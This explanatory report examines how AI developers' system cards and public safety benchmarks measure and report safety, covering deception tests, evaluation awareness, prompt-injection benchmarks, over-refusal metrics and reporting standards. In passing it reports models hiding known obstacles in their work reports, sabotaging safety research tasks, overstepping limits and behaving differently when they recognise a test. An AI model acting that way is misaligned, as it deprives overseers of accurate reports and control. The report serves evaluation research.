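The competitor looks safer than OpenAI's model on the filtered test but less safe on the full one. OpenAI removed only prompts that its own model passed, so the filtered score leaves out the competitor's failures on those prompts.

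Comparisons between OpenAI's own models are easier to interpret but still imperfect. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower on this test than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real regression in how the model handles requests about illicit activities.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 depend on the instructions the model is given. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Businesses that build products on the model won't necessarily include those instructions, so neither result describes every customer's experience.

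#### Deception and honesty

OpenAI mostly tests for deception in work tasks. The GPT-6 Astra card includes one test on coding and one in which the model's search tool is broken. In the "Blocker Deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI found that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was more honest than earlier models in some ways and less honest in others. It was less likely to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. The first result is the closest to OpenAI's measure, but the two still differ, because a model can fail to mention an obstacle without claiming to have finished.

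Tests of factual questions add another choice, because a model can decline to answer. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Suppose an old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 15 incorrectly, and a new one answers 58 correctly and 24 incorrectly. The new model gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, but subtracting incorrect answers from correct ones gives almost the same score for both models, 35 for the old and 34 for the new. A company could accurately describe the new model as more knowledgeable, more prone to making things up, or about the same, depending on which measure it reports.

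#### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so developers now try to measure this awareness. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity during simulated conversations. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reports the percentage of transcripts that score 6 or higher. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

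The 43% figure counts only transcripts that scored 6 or more, which requires internal signs connecting the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Transcripts in which the model was aware but didn't act on it score between 2 and 5, as do those where the evidence is weak. The share in which the model realised it was being tested could therefore be well above 43%. cheema criticises the wording as confusing and points out that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

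OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, lists a section on "verbalized metagaming", which covers what a model writes about the test it is taking. Counting written remarks would miss any cases where a model recognises a test without writing about it, but Anthropic's method might detect them. A lower figure from OpenAI therefore wouldn't show that its model was less aware.

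#### Where the names match exactly

Some tests have the same or nearly the same name in both companies' reports. Both companies use HealthBench, a set of health questions from OpenAI, and both test how well a model can control what its written reasoning reveals. Both also have a test on predicting how well modified viral shells package genetic material. These tests are better candidates for comparison than the measures in the table, but the companies may still have used different questions, tools or numbers of attempts.

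OpenAI now seems to use the stricter format for virology. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for biology research, lists a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". OpenAI's method may therefore be closer to SecureBio's than it was in 2025. The new scores aren't directly comparable with o3's 59%, since a more capable model could easily score lower on the harder version.

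Developers can even use tests with the same name for opposite purposes. Anthropic lists ExploitGym among its measures of cyber capability, where a high score suggests danger because it means the model is good at exploiting weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses difficult ExploitGym problems to check whether GPT-6 Astra will decline to exploit a honeypot, a target that testers planted to tempt it. A high score on OpenAI's test therefore suggests restraint.

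### Which version of the model did they test?

Model names can be as ambiguous as metric names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tests Mythos to find out what the model can do and Fable to find out what ordinary users will experience. It notes in each section of the card which one it tested.

The card is less clear about what "Mythos" means. In the summary, Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but the section on evaluations describes it as having none. Anthropic tests a separate "helpful-only" version, which it also describes as having no safeguards. The difference between permissive safeguards and none matters to someone who wants to know how a vetted customer's version of Mythos would handle a harmful request.

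Safeguards can change scores on benchmarks that don't measure safety. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with harmless tasks. When triggered, these safeguards can pass a task to an older model. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking company found that Opus 4.8 was doing some of the hardest tasks.

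Because Fable 5.1 hands some requests to a fallback model, its attack success rate depends on whether the fallback model's answers are counted. paddo notes that in Anthropic's own tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 occurred while the fallback model was answering. Suppose a tester makes 200 attacks, Fable handles 150 without a failure, and the fallback model handles 50 and fails five times. The attack success rate is 2.5% for the product, 0% for Fable alone and 10% for the fallback model. A customer needs the product's rate, because an attacker can succeed through either model.

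Testers can also leave out tasks on which a fallback model stepped in. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI pointed out that Fable's result excluded nine such tasks. If the test had 100 tasks and Fable solved 55 of the other 91, its score would be about 60%. Counting the nine as failures would give 55%, and counting them as successes would give 64%. On a test of that size, the way the nine tasks are counted could change Fable's score by up to nine points, which is more than the reported gap between the two models.

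Developers sometimes mix up the versions themselves. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable had done best on one benchmark from maximum to high. Publishing a list of corrections is good practice, but anyone who copied the mislabeled figures in the first two days would have attributed them to the wrong version.

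In its own cards, Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from those companies' published results or from public leaderboards, and runs only some of the tests itself. A row with four companies' scores may therefore combine several test procedures, even though it looks like one experiment.

### What outside reviewers found

The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the new card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal test software or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. Simula found similar practices at the other companies.

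Simula's researchers also argue that Anthropic placed bad news beneath reassuring headlines. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic's card included this finding and declines in how the model handled prompt injection and the risk of self-harm. Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

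The declines Simula describes are compatible with Anthropic's later statement that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on one prompt-injection benchmark. The two findings are about different models, and a model can become more robust to one set of attacks while becoming less robust to others. Someone who remembered only that prompt injection "got worse" or "got better" would have trouble reconciling them.

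Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test questions that ended up in training data. But it criticises Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about this contamination, and for using a background safeguard that weakened the model on some advanced tasks without users' knowledge. Besides raising a question of honesty, a hidden safeguard makes outside tests hard to interpret, because testers may blame the model for a failure that the safeguard caused.

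One criterion that no report met in 2025 was stating in advance what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reviewers still complain about this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

Anthropic's evidence on this included an exercise in which teams of experts wrote research plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans written with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first measure suggests a large increase in help, but the second suggests that the plans would rarely work. Without a stated rule for combining the two measures, readers can't check the decision, even if they accept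 every number.

In the review of GPT-6.2, Mowshowitz also questions whether models with the same scores are equally safe. OpenAI found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested, so the same score may be less reassuring. Giving both models the same test doesn't solve this problem, because they may react to it differently.

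*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, sets a broader standard. Readers should be able to trace a developer's reasoning from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to safeguards and the remaining risk. A report can include a lot of candid detail and still fall short of this standard. Meeting it would not necessarily make reports comparable, since two developers could each justify their decisions well using tests that have nothing in common.

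### What the developers use these tests for

Developers can fairly respond that they use many of these tests to check whether a new model is safer than the last one, and that they didn't design most of them to rank companies. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Running such a test on a competitor's model would do little to help OpenAI decide whether to release its own.

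Comparisons within one company still depend on the procedure staying the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in practice, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI mentions the missing safeguards only for the older model. If the newer one had them, they would account for part of the improvement.

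A monitor can also miss more misbehaviour in a newer model, making that model look safer than it is. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's result doesn't show that this happened, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how well the monitor works on each model.

Other tests help a company decide whether a model has crossed one of its own risk thresholds. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-1 level, which covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which requires the ability to replace rare experts. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability on its own scale. Each company uses its rating to determine which safeguards to apply, and a reader can't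 translate one rating into the other without comparing the definitions.

For this purpose, a rough test may be good enough. In a test of whether models could run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Google DeepMind described its estimates of how much harm Gemini 3 Pro could do as "highly uncertain" given the lack of historical data. Neither company presents these results as precise measurements that others could compare with their own.

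The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Two reports from the same company can therefore both describe a model as "below the threshold" while using different thresholds.

Developers also have reasons to withhold some details needed for comparison. Reed and colleagues suggest that a full account of how testers got a model to perform at its best might help attackers or reveal commercially valuable methods. Publishing test questions could let them leak into training data, which would spoil the test. Anthropic published its August report with redactions.

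These concerns apply to some details more than others. Telling readers that a virology test had one correct choice per question, or that the fallback model answered nine tasks, doesn't help an attacker. For sensitive details, Reed and colleagues recommend giving the full account to an independent third party who can publicly confirm that the testing was sound, and publishing an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Such a check would let readers trust a score more, but they would still need to know enough about the procedure to decide whether another company's score measures the same thing.

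## Do safety benchmarks that share metric names agree about which models are safer?

Anyone can run a public benchmark on every company's models, which avoids one problem with developers' own tests. But there are many of these benchmarks, and they often reuse one another's metric names. *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue by Abiodun Solanke, covers 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how they define their metrics. Solanke calls it a "metric collision" when benchmarks use the same or nearly the same name for different measurements.

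### One name, several standards

Solanke rates "safety score" among the most misleading metric names. In the benchmark NESSiE, a model is safe if it doesn't reveal forbidden information. CASTLE, which tests whether answers are safe for individual students, averages several aspects of safety with equal weights. MedSafetyBench uses a weighted score for medical safety.

The invented marks below, for two health chatbots, show how this could affect a choice between them.

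| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps secrets | 100 | 80 |
| Treats patients politely | 100 | 80 |
| Gives correct doses | 55 | 80 |
| Safety score if only leaks count | 100 | 80 |
| Safety score with equal weights | 85 | 80 |
| Safety score if doses count for 60% and the rest for 20% each | 73 | 80 |

X is safer by the first two definitions and Y by the third.

A high "refusal rate" can be good or bad, depending on the benchmark. In SafetyPrompts, it is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, so higher is better. OR-Bench measures how often a model refuses safe requests, so lower is better. A model that refused everything would get the best possible score on the SafetyPrompts measure and the worst possible score on OR-Bench's. T3 rewards a model for abstaining when it can't be sure of the answer.

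In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Ranking models from best to worst by their "refusal rate" on harmful requests would therefore give roughly the opposite order from ranking them by their "refusal rate" on harmless requests.

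NESSiE's third metric counts a pair of matching tasks as correct only if the model withholds the forbidden information in one and gives the permitted information in the other. This can't be calculated from separate scores for withholding and answering, because a model that withholds correctly in 90 of 100 pairs and answers correctly in 90 may do both in as many as 90 pairs or as few as 80.

The catalogue's examples show that collisions exist, but not how common they are or how often they change which model looks safer. Solanke didn't use a program to count collisions across the whole catalogue, and acknowledges that a count would strengthen the argument. Solanke is also the only author, so the severity ratings are one person's judgement. Some of the colliding names aren't identical, such as OR-Bench's "over-refusal rate" and T3's "wise refusal rate", and the difference gives a careful reader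 some warning.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested whether benchmarks rank models similarly. They ran twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and used published results for ODCV-Bench. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks at the user's request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

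The table shows six of the models. Higher scores are less safe, and 1.00 is the maximum.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

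Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo.

To summarise the agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Each benchmark ranks the models, and each model's ranks are added up. If there are no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks, n the number of models, and S the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If four benchmarks rank three models identically, the totals are 4, 8 and 12, S is 32, and W is 1. If the benchmarks disagree so thoroughly that every model ends up with the same total, W is 0.

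Even random rankings produce some agreement, because some models get better totals than others by chance. With m benchmarks, the average W for random rankings is 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the eleven models with complete results, which means random rankings would produce at least this much agreement about 94% of the time.

A W of 0.10 means that the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was about −0.2, so there is no sign of general agreement. Some benchmarks could still be related, because the average would hide agreement between two of them if a third ranked the models in the opposite order. With so few models, W would also have had to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the test could easily miss modest agreement.

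InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to the result because ten of the eleven models scored zero on it, and Grok's 0.02 is a single failure in 50 tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of another set of safety benchmarks, points out that a dataset can target the right concept and still fail to distinguish the tested models. Such a dataset may still work for weaker models, as InjecAgent did for Llama 4 Maverick.

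W also depends on how one handles such ties. The rounded scores in the paper give a W of 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Both are higher than the published 0.10 but below 0.25, so the conclusion stays the same.

#### A column that may be upside down

The AgentDojo scores are hard to reconcile with other evidence. They imply that all 250 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, but all 50 InjecAgent attacks on the same model failed. On Gray Swan's benchmark, fewer than one in 20 single attempts succeeded against its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

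One possible explanation for the low agreement is an ambiguous metric name. Li and colleagues calculated AgentDojo's attack success rate as one minus a value called "security". If the software used "security" for the share of attacks that succeeded, the subtraction reversed the scores. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would then have an attack success rate of 0.00, the best possible. Among the eleven models with complete results, Grok 4.20 would be the least safe on all four benchmarks. Recalculated from the rounded scores with the correction for ties, W, the measure of agreement between benchmarks, would rise from 0.19 to 0.56, which is strong evidence of agreement.

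The AgentDojo column may be reversed, but this is unconfirmed. Li and colleagues consider the scores of 1.00 to be real vulnerability, partly because the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's five settings. But the rankings would agree just as well if the whole column were reversed. Li and colleagues have released their results, so someone could check. Until then, a W of 0.10 is weak evidence that safety benchmarks contradict each other.

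#### Disagreement without ambiguity

Even if the scores are right, they don't show that ambiguous metrics caused the disagreement. The benchmarks mostly cover different risks, and a model can be good at refusing a criminal's request but bad at noticing instructions hidden in an email, so the benchmarks could correctly rank models differently. Li and colleagues likewise describe their result as consistent with safety having independent dimensions.

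The result is a reason not to call any one of these scores a model's "safety". The study's fairest test of ambiguity is the comparison between AgentDojo and InjecAgent, because both report attack success rates for prompt injection. Their values clearly differ, but nearly all the models tie on one of the two benchmarks, so it is impossible to tell whether their rankings differ.

### Holding the risk fixed

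A better experiment would measure one risk under several definitions. Ideally, researchers would save each model's responses and score them repeatedly, changing only the rule or the judge, so that any change in the ranking must come from the scoring.

Several teams have tested this and mostly found that the ranking of models holds. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored six models' responses to harmful requests using 12 differently worded instructions for the judge. On average, two wordings put about 94% of model pairs in the same order. MiniMax's model remained the safest and DeepSeek's the least safe, while the four in between sometimes changed places. The scores were much less stable than the ranking. For requests involving copyright, changing the wording shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by about 40 percentage points.

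Other studies found the same pattern with different judges:

- *EmbodiSafety* (2026), on AI for robots, rescored five models with two new judges. No score moved by more than 1.5 points. One judge kept the original order in both parts of the test, and the other reordered only three models that had been within 1.9 points of one another.
- *KSAFE-MM* (2026), on risks specific to Korean culture, tried four ways of using two judges' verdicts on 12 models. The most and least vulnerable models were the same each time, although the average attack success rate on one part of the test was 33% with one judge and 24% with the other.
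- *UniSAFE* (2026), on models that handle several media, found that human raters, three AI judges and the judges' combined verdict all ranked the models identically.

This is good evidence that a change of judge need not matter when models' scores are far apart. But these studies changed the definition only slightly, because every judge was meant to apply roughly the same idea of harm. None compared, for example, a no-leak rule with a weighted medical score.

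Individual verdicts can also change while the ranking stays stable. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policy that judges apply. The responses kept nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of responses switched between pass and fail. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, changed up to 10.5% of one judge's verdicts.

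Changing more of the procedure can completely change the ranking. *SafetyRepro* (2026) tested three small open models on XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and varied the harness. Changing the settings alone could produce all six possible rankings of the three models. On every alignment benchmark the study examined, at least one pair of models changed places.

That is a demanding standard, since a single reversal among many combinations of settings fails it. If the three models are nearly tied, small effects can easily produce every order. The result shows that a tester could choose settings to favour a particular model, but not that two honest testers would usually disagree.

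### Different benchmarks for the same concept

Public benchmarks differ in their questions and scoring. To find out whether benchmarks with the same aim agree, Desai and colleagues grouped their 56 benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They excluded eight that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the rest ranked the models.

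Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models differently, whereas benchmarks for the same capability usually gave similar rankings. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were near zero or negative.

Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers scored by an AI judge, predicted agreement between tests better than sharing a concept did. In a statistical model that included both, format had about twice the effect. When the researchers classified formats only by whether they used an AI judge, sharing a concept no longer helped predict agreement. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests with free answers.

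Desai and colleagues also looked at tests of gender and racial bias, which come closer to the ideal experiment because several benchmarks cover both. Each benchmark's gender results agreed more with its own race results than with another benchmark's gender results, even though tests that measure gender bias should agree with each other. The design of the test seems to have affected the results more than the kind of bias did.

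One widely used bias test, BBQ, may partly measure reasoning. In one example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model.

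These weak correlations are the strongest evidence that safety benchmarks with a shared label can disagree about models, but the cause could be either that some benchmarks measure their concept badly or that the concept has several parts that don't necessarily correlate. For example, a model could avoid racist insults and still make unfair guesses about people's incomes. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations as proof of bad design, and their own broad labels may have grouped tests that weren't meant to measure the same thing. The effect of question format is harder to attribute to different parts of a concept, because whether a question is multiple choice has nothing to do with what counts as bias.

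### Two auditing tools on the same scenarios

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compares two tools on the same scenarios and models. In both tools, one AI model, the auditor, questions the model under test, and another, the judge, rates the conversation. SimpleAudit, which the researchers built, gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Anthropic's Petri rates conversations on 38 scales from 1 to 10, including one called "concerning", where higher is worse.

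SimpleAudit and Petri could both distinguish safe models from copies altered to stop them refusing, so either would have worked for someone who only wanted to detect that change. When a random run of the safe model was compared with a random run of its altered copy, SimpleAudit gave the safe model the better score at least 89% of the time, and Petri's "concerning" scale did so at least 99% of the time.

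Yet the researchers call the two tools' scores "not directly commensurable". Converting Petri's scores to a 0–100 scale wouldn't help, because the tools construct their scores differently. Petri's auditor can also use tools, while SimpleAudit's only sends messages. Petri also has several scales rather than a single score, and the one for unprompted bizarre behaviour did no better than chance at identifying the altered copies for two of the three model sizes.

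The altered copies are an easy test, and the study didn't compare how the tools rank ordinary models that are closer in safety. However, Gautam and colleagues did apply two definitions to the same responses when they used SimpleAudit to compare Borealis and Gemma 3, two models that a Norwegian public agency might consider. The largest Borealis model had a better overall average score than the largest Gemma 3 model (43.7 against 37.6) and fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%).

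On the scenarios about language, however, Borealis scored 1.6 points higher than Gemma on average but had critical failures 3.8 percentage points more often. An agency choosing by average score would pick Borealis for this work, while one most concerned about the worst failures would pick Gemma. The gap in average scores is too small to rely on, but the two metrics can disagree even without random variation, because a model with many good answers and a few terrible ones can have a higher average than a consistently mediocre model and still be more dangerous.

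### Where the definitions come from

Benchmark makers could avoid some of these differences by taking their definitions from a common source. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They caution that their manually coded counts indicate trends rather than exact figures. Even those 79 may not be comparable with one another, because two benchmarks can follow different regulations.

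Most benchmarks also don't measure how severe a failure is. In the same review, 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

Which model looks safer can also depend on whether a metric accounts for the number of users. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to made-up mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But by the researchers' rough estimate, the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use it. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate per conversation, while a health agency deciding which company to contact first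 may need the total harm.

Even with a shared definition, people would still have to decide what counts as harm. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, who had different views on disagreement among raters. Some saw it as a fault to fix. One of them, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful, and described using training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of rating to bring experts closer to agreement. Another developer saw disagreement as information, because the stereotypes that matter in Western countries may differ from those that matter elsewhere, and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of opinion.

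Two benchmarks can disagree about which model is safer because they combine raters' judgments differently. Suppose models A and B each produce 100 responses. For A, 60% of raters judge each of 40 responses harmful, and no rater judges the rest harmful. For B, every rater judges the same 30 responses harmful, and no rater judges the other 70 harmful. A benchmark that labels each response by majority vote gives A a harm rate of 40% and B 30%, so B looks safer. One that averages all the ratings gives A 24% and B 30%, so A looks safer. Both benchmarks could use the same raters and call the result the "harmful response rate".

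The interviewees who worked in industry said they evaluated their own deployed systems with red teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' professional networks and social media, can't represent the whole field. But if the practice is common, contradictions between public benchmarks matter most to buyers and regulators, who usually can't see a company's internal results.

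## Which remedies have been tried in AI evaluation, and do they work?

Buyers and regulators who rely on published scores need evaluators to agree on how to produce and report them. Evaluators have tried several ways to reach that agreement, and nearly all have a counterpart in software engineering.

### Shared harnesses

The simplest remedy is for everyone to run the same code, as US defence contractors do when they count lines with a common program. Widely used harnesses include EleutherAI's evaluation harness, Stanford's HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such software partly because evaluators who write their own code may introduce errors. It also advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, every setting and the exact state of the code.

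The Network suggests labelling each version of a test with three numbers. The first changes when evaluators redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. The third number still matters when comparing scores, because a bug fix can affect some models more than others. For example, if a grading rule marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2", fixing it will raise the scores of models that tend to answer in decimals and leave the others unchanged.

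Even rerunning a benchmark with the same harness doesn't always reproduce the score. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer with HELM's published records. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the models' word choices could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, the published records for Pythia, a free model from EleutherAI, contained only empty answers with scores of zero, whereas the rerun produced real answers with low scores. A third test could not be compared because the same HELM recipe had selected different questions, which the researchers traced to a change in row order in the software that prepares the data.

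The remaining disagreements were smaller. But these cases show that the harness's version number isn't enough, because a score also depends on the software underneath the harness and on how the model is served. The researchers could find the causes because they had a record of each answer. With only the two averages, they would have seen a gap but not its cause, or no gap at all if the errors had cancelled out.

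A shared harness also leaves many settings to the user. In *SafetyRepro*, changing only the settings produced every possible ranking of three small models.

### Reporting checklists

Park gave people who count lines of code a checklist of what to include. STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues used to audit three safety reports, is a similar tool for AI developers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and its criteria fall into six groups.

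| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human ones |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the prompting methods |
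| Model performance | Averages, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | Who the human experts were, and how their test differed from the model's |
| Results interpretation | What would have disproved the conclusion, and how much time there was to interpret results before release |

Each criterion has minimum requirements for partial credit and a longer list for full credit. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body instead.

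The criteria would help readers notice when a familiar test has changed. For its o3 report, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols into one with open-ended answers, to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more useful, but point out that outsiders need good documentation to follow them. Someone who missed this change might compare o3's score with another model's multiple-choice score and underestimate o3.

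STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough account of a bad test. The first version also leaves out red teaming, so it doesn't cover most attack success rates. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to fields such as cybersecurity.

It is harder to say whether developers follow STREAM. The three reports that Reed and colleagues audited all came out before the standard, so the audit provides a baseline but can't show whether STREAM has had an effect. In November 2026, Mowshowitz still had to ask what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, a question that STREAM's first group of criteria covers. That is only one criterion, and the Mythos 5.2 report may do better on others.

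### Common formats and metric registries

Even a complete checklist is hard to use if the answers are scattered across hundreds of reports in different formats. Batzner and colleagues therefore designed a common file format for results, called Every Eval Ever, with help from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers. Each file records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the metric means. It can also include every prompt and answer.

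One field specifies whether a lower score is better. A score of 0.31 could be good if it measures toxic language but poor if it is the share of coding tasks solved. A field like this might have prevented the doubt over whether the AgentDojo scores in the study by Li and colleagues are reversed.

The project provides programs that convert the output of EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect, so evaluators don't have to fill in the files by hand. By May 2026 its database held more than 200,000 results. But many contributors took results from existing leaderboards and papers, so its size shows that the format works for many kinds of results, not that developers have adopted it.

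A common format can't supply information that nobody recorded. In 98% of the database's rows, the platform that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of rows include the temperature.

The format also helps with ambiguous metric names, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. To calculate it, evaluators divide the model's total prediction error by the length of the text and take the exponential of the result. Some scripts measure the length in tokens and others in words, with these results for two models:

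| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Llama is better by both measures, but its perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's per token and only 28% lower per word. This is because Llama splits words into more tokens (about 1.28 per word, compared with 1.05 for OPT, judging by these figures), which spreads its total error over more tokens. A model that splits words finely enough could have a lower perplexity per token than another while predicting the text worse.

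In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke proposes avoiding such confusion by giving every benchmark a registry entry with each metric's exact meaning, judge, aggregation rule and departures from the standard definition. This would give AI safety the official list that software engineers never had for the versions of LCOM. But somebody has to maintain such a list, and Solanke classifies the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks in the catalogue as stale.

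#### What the databases reveal

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that traces each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric. For the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the tool shows that the score is for accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. A reader then knows not to compare it with a score on the whole of MATH.

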